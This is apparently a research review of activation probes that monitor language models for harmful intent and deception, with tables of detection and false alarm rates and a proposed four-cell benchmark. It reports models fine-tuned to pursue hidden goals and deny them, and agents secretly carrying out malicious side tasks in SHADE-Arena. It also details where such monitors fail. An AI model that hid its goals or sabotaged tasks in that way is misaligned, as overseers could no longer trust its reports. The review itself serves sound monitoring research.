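Tests of harmful-intent probes often compare dangerous requests with requests about other subjects. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer nonlinear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. On one collection of plain harmful and harmless prompts, it flagged 98.5% of the harmful ones, and 99.7% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. But the test did not pair harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, so the probe may have scored this well just by detecting dangerous subjects.

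*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses such pairs, with one request asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work on the same topic in similar terms. For example, adapting malware for an unauthorised attack involves much the same vocabulary as analysing it after a break-in. Language models wrote the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. The 450 pairs form four separate sets, and the main results come from a set of 70.

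These pairs test a different conjunction from the one involving deception. A request should trigger an alarm if it both has a dangerous topic and asks for a harmful action. The legitimate request has only the dangerous topic, so it is a partial case.

The probes had no such cases in training. Schwarz computed a difference-of-means direction for each of five models from 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and 100 in Alpaca, a collection of everyday ones. Schwarz set each model's threshold at the score that 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests exceeded, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the pairs. The broad test in the table compares 320 further AdvBench requests with 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

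| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

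The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 3 of the 250 XSTest prompts, so a developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

The probes carried some information about the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a monitor applies one threshold to every topic. Suppose a request to spread malware scores 9 and a request to analyse it scores 7, while a request to shoplift scores 6 and a request to prevent shoplifting scores 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to flag the request to shoplift also flags the request to analyse malware.

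Better thresholds helped only partly. Schwarz set new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. The other three sets gave similar results with the original thresholds, which blocked between 47% and 100% of legitimate requests.

### Changing the classifier and changing the data

Schwarz also trained three other classifiers on the original training data: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. These blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked the requests somewhat better than the original difference-of-means probe, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893. More flexible boundaries did not solve the problem, which suggests that it came mainly from the training data.

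Training on the pairs worked much better. On three of the models, Schwarz trained the same three types of classifier on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others. The AUROCs were 0.980 to 0.995, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 4% and 11%. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also worked on two of the larger sets, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982. The activations therefore contained the distinction, and a linear probe could detect it once the training data included partial cases.

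This supports training a probe on the exact condition, but a control with no activations weakens the evidence. Schwarz trained classifiers only on the words of the requests or on short strings of letters from them. With the original training data, these classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test and 0.535 to 0.567 on the 70 pairs. So a classifier can do well on the broad test without activations, although the activation probes kept more of the distinction on the pairs.

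When Schwarz trained these text classifiers on the pairs, however, the classifiers scored about 0.955 on pairs left out of training, and activations added no measurable information to the text features. The requests must therefore contain cues to the label in their wording, perhaps because the language models that wrote them describe legitimate work in characteristic ways. Another language model judged that 93% of the pairs shared a topic but only 72% shared a form of request. Some of the success after retraining may come from these cues.

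A broader training set can help even without labels from the pairs. Schwarz assembled 4,082 other requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and used them to fit two methods that account for how much the activations vary in each direction. With thresholds set on the same requests, the methods caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, they blocked fewer legitimate requests (5% to 14%) but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones. Schwarz also changed the prompt format and the pooling, so the improvement may not come from the data alone.

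### What harmful-intent probes detect

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes the method that Schwarz adapted, and both used training examples from the same two collections. Its probes separated harmful requests from XSTest prompts with average AUROCs of at least 0.975 across 12 models. Given Schwarz's results with the same sort of probe, these scores are weak evidence of how the probes would handle legitimate requests on dangerous topics.

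The paper also shows that the label in these collections is easy to predict from punctuation. AdvBench requests all end in a full stop, and Alpaca requests almost never do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so the punctuation was removed before activations were computed.

One of the paper's two harm directions came from the highest value across tokens and the other from the last token, and they were 73 degrees apart. Removing the last-token direction from the activations changed the AUROC of a probe trained on the highest values by at most 0.020, so that probe barely used the last-token direction. Yet each direction worked when applied to the other kind of activation, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. For the combined condition, the angle between a harm direction and a deception direction is therefore informative only if both come from the same tokens,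 layer and pooling method. Otherwise, a large angle could reflect how the directions were extracted instead of a difference between the concepts.

Probes with high AUROCs can also differ widely at a practical threshold. In Gemma 3, the training that turns the base model into an assistant rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees. A probe trained on the base model still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the assistant, compared with 0.979 for the assistant's own probe. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the base model's probe caught only 17.5% of harmful requests, while the assistant's own probe caught 75.1%. ShieldGemma, a text safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same data but caught only 30% of harmful requests at that rate.

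In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) changed how a probe combines token scores because earlier probes raised false alarms on technical vocabulary, despite training on plenty of harmless scientific text. They worked on conversations about chemical and biological weapons, where experts with harmless aims use the same terms as attackers. They blame the false alarms on pooling methods that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result.

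Their probe averages the scores in each run of 16 tokens and takes the mean of the eight highest averages. Training also penalizes uneven scores within a harmless conversation. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong baselines. On shorter conversations about high-stakes subjects in general, it was only slightly better than the method it builds on and sometimes worse than the best alternative.

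The eight runs can all come from the same part of the conversation. Each run starts one token after the last, so neighbouring runs share 15 of their 16 tokens, and one extreme token can raise all eight. This is probably why the penalty on uneven scores matters.

Spreading the evidence over more tokens should help when a chemistry lesson briefly mentions a nerve agent. It helps less with partial cases of harmful intent combined with deception. For example, an open request for malware can contain evidence of harm throughout but lacks deception.

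### Deception with the wording held constant

For deception, the closest equivalent to a matched pair is a sentence that is a lie from one speaker and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues created such cases with eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6 27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. Each version pursues a hidden goal and denies it when asked. The researchers asked each one about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The denials look alike, but only denials of the model's own goal are lies.

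The probe was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so this is not a test of linear probes. Its AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last. Activations can therefore reveal some lies that the transcript cannot. But the researchers did as well with a simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe.

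Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested for the opposite mistake. They applied two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes to honest text that superficially resembles deception, such as sarcasm, recitation, translation and speech in a persona. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. Nobody is deceived in these examples, so they are partial cases only if their content is harmful. For example, a sarcastic but open request for malware could set off both a harm detector and one of these deception probes.

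Neither experiment varied harm and deception together. A probe could pass separate tests for harm and deception and still fail on the combination, because the presence of one may change the score for the other.

### Existing datasets by cell

Sorting the usual datasets by the four cases shows what each can and cannot test:

| Dataset | Positive examples | Negative examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
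| AdvBench against Alpaca | Mostly open harm, with some requests for scams | Neither condition | No labels for deception, and different topics |
| Schwarz's pairs | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests on the same topic | No labels for deception |
| Roleplaying | Deception, some of it harmful | Honest replies in similar scenarios | No labels for harm |
| Insider trading | Both conditions | Wrongdoing that the model admits | No harmless deception |
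| Convincing game and gender secret | Deception only | Neither condition | No harmful intent |
| Harm-pressure sets | Lies that withhold hazardous knowledge | Honest answers to hazardous questions | Cell depends on whose intent counts |
| SHADE-Arena | Both conditions | Mostly neither condition | No clear partial cases |

The insider trading scenario comes closest to including a useful partial case. In its *report* version, an honest reply admits wrongdoing, so the test compares harm with deception against harm without it. A good result would show that a probe can separate those two cases in this one scenario, but an ordinary deception probe could do that and still flag the poker bluff, which is deceptive but harmless.

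The harm-pressure sets from Liars' Bench are harder to place, because the model's wrong answer or false denial keeps dangerous information from the user. If the monitor is meant to detect harmful intent in the user, and the user really means harm, the lie belongs with the frauds and the correct answer belongs with the open malware request. If it is meant to detect harmful intent in the model, the lie is a harmless deception, told to protect people. The question alone doesn't establish the user's intent. Mahadik and Skapars use the multiple-choice set and roleplaying as two of their five deception datasets. This is reasonable for a deception probe, but pooling the same data as positives for the combined condition would mix examples from different cells.

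Many role-play datasets, which seem an obvious source of harmless deception, use different prompts for true and false answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* introduces 8,916 responses from models acting either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician. In the data as generated, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can predict the label perfectly from the prompt. The paper fixes this by putting both answers after the same character prompt. A dataset for the combined condition would need the same precaution and a separate label for whether the character means harm.

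SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and software tasks for agents, provides realistic examples of the full combination. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to carry out a malicious side task. Across 700 runs in 14 scenarios, their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The negative examples were steps from honest runs and steps that the agent took before starting the side task.

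These negatives include neither agents that do something harmful with the user's knowledge nor agents that secretly do something harmless. The probe reads the model's activations after the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and an agent with a harmless secret task would also have to answer yes to be truthful. The result therefore shows that probes can detect unrequested actions, but not that they can tell malicious ones from innocent ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect false alarms to be a problem in deployment. In BashArena, a second set of tasks with longer runs, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down.

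Taking each cell from a different dataset would bring back the format problem, and no existing collection seems to contain all four cells with shared topics and formats.

### Partial cases in a million conversations

The gap matters because partial cases are probably far more common than the full combination. In an invented example, a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 combine harmful intent and deception, 10,000 have only harmful intent, and 50,000 have only deception, mostly games and fiction. The table compares two monitors that each catch 90% of the combined cases and falsely flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. One flags 10% of partial cases and the other flags 1%.

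| Kind of conversation | Number | Alarms, 10% of partial cases flagged | Alarms, 1% of partial cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful intent only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Deception only | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Neither | 939,900 | 940 | 940 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 7,030 | 1,630 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | | 1.3% | 5.5% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. At 1.3% precision, reviewers read 78 flagged conversations for each real case, and at 5.5% they read 18.

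A developer who tested only on ordinary conversations would measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% and expect a precision of about 8%. If the monitor also flags 10% of partial cases, its precision is actually 1.3%, and cutting the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations by a factor of ten raises it only to 1.5%. If the monitor flags 1% of partial cases, the same cut raises precision from 5.5% to 11.5%.

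Schwarz's results suggest that even 10% could be optimistic for a probe trained without partial cases. The best of the five original probes blocked 69% of legitimate requests. If a monitor flagged partial cases at that rate, it would raise about 42,000 alarms to catch 90 frauds. The comparison is loose because the legitimate requests had no harmful intent.

Low precision is easier to tolerate if alarms go to a stronger classifier instead of a person. The monitor that flags 10% of partial cases would still send on only 0.7% of traffic. But the system would then rely almost entirely on the stronger classifier to tell the combination from its parts.

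### A test that would separate the four views

To measure the false alarm rate on partial cases, researchers need all four cells within each topic. For banking, they could have a model write these emails:

| | Deception | No deception |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intent** | Fraud: the email says that savings must move to a "safe account", which belongs to a thief. | Extortion: the email threatens to publish a customer's records unless the customer pays, and the sender means it. |
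| **No harmful intent** | Drill: the bank sends the same false warning to staff who have agreed to fraud training. | Notice: the bank truthfully warns customers about a new scam. |

The fraud and the drill can use the same email word for word, so its purpose is clear only from the instructions before it. The extortion email and the notice can match that email in length and tone. Researchers would repeat this set of four for perhaps 20 topics, such as medicine, property and recruitment, and write each email in several formats.

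An example is labelled as having harmful intent if the instructions state a harmful purpose, and as deceptive if the model knowingly writes something to mislead the reader. Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data offer a way to establish what the model knows, because the facts appear earlier in the conversation and any contradiction is visible in the transcript. For example, the instructions could state who owns the "safe account". The instructions for honest and deceptive emails should have the same form, or the probe could predict the label from the form.

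*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* shows one way to check that no such shortcut remains. It uses 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios, so that every rule and scenario appears once with each label. A classifier given only the words had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Examples of a conjunction can't be balanced this way, because harmful intent and deception each make the positive label more likely. Researchers can instead train a word classifier on the same examples and report how far the probe outperforms it on each partial case.

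The cells must also be large enough to estimate false alarm rates. If a probe raises no false alarms on 300 drills, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true false alarm rate on similar drills is below 1%. If it raises none on 70 drills, they can rule out only rates above about 4%. Researchers should report a separate false alarm rate for each negative cell.

The main experiment trains on all four cells and tests on topics left out of training. Researchers then repeat it with one cell missing from training altogether. They set thresholds without looking at the test topics. The four approaches should behave differently:

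| Approach | New topics, all four cells in training | Extortion or drills missing | Frauds missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe for the exact condition | Less accurate than on familiar topics | Flags many of the missing cases | Impossible to train |
| A probe on a few shared directions | Loses less accuracy than the full probe | Flags many of the missing cases | Impossible to train |
| Separate detectors joined by a rule | Accurate if both detectors transfer | Stays accurate | Stays accurate |
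| A nonlinear or second-stage classifier | Beats every linear probe | Depends on its other training | Depends on its other training |

If the full probe does as well on new topics as on familiar ones, there is little reason to restrict it to a few directions. If the restricted probe transfers better, it should also beat one restricted to the same number of random directions. Both versions still have the missing-cell problem from the worked example.

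Separate detectors can be trained even when one cell is missing, because any three cells still include, for each part, one pair that differs only in that part. Without frauds, for example, extortion and notices differ only in harm, while drills and notices differ only in deception. A rule can then combine the detectors trained on these two pairs. This approach fails if harm looks different when deception is also present, and testing on frauds would show this directly.

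The case for a more complex classifier depends on how well linear probes perform when trained on all four cells. If they reject extortion and drills as reliably as nonlinear probes trained on the same examples, the linear form is not the obstacle. Schwarz's results with retrained probes suggest that it is not. In the compliance study, retrained probes still performed well below a language model that reasoned step by step, which suggests that a more complex classifier might help. But that study's condition is an XOR of rule and scenario, which is harder for a linear probe than a conjunction.

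Researchers can get the interaction strength *c* and the amount of noise from the same activations. Before training any detectors, they can put these values into the model from the worked example to predict how many frauds a rule combining two detectors will miss.
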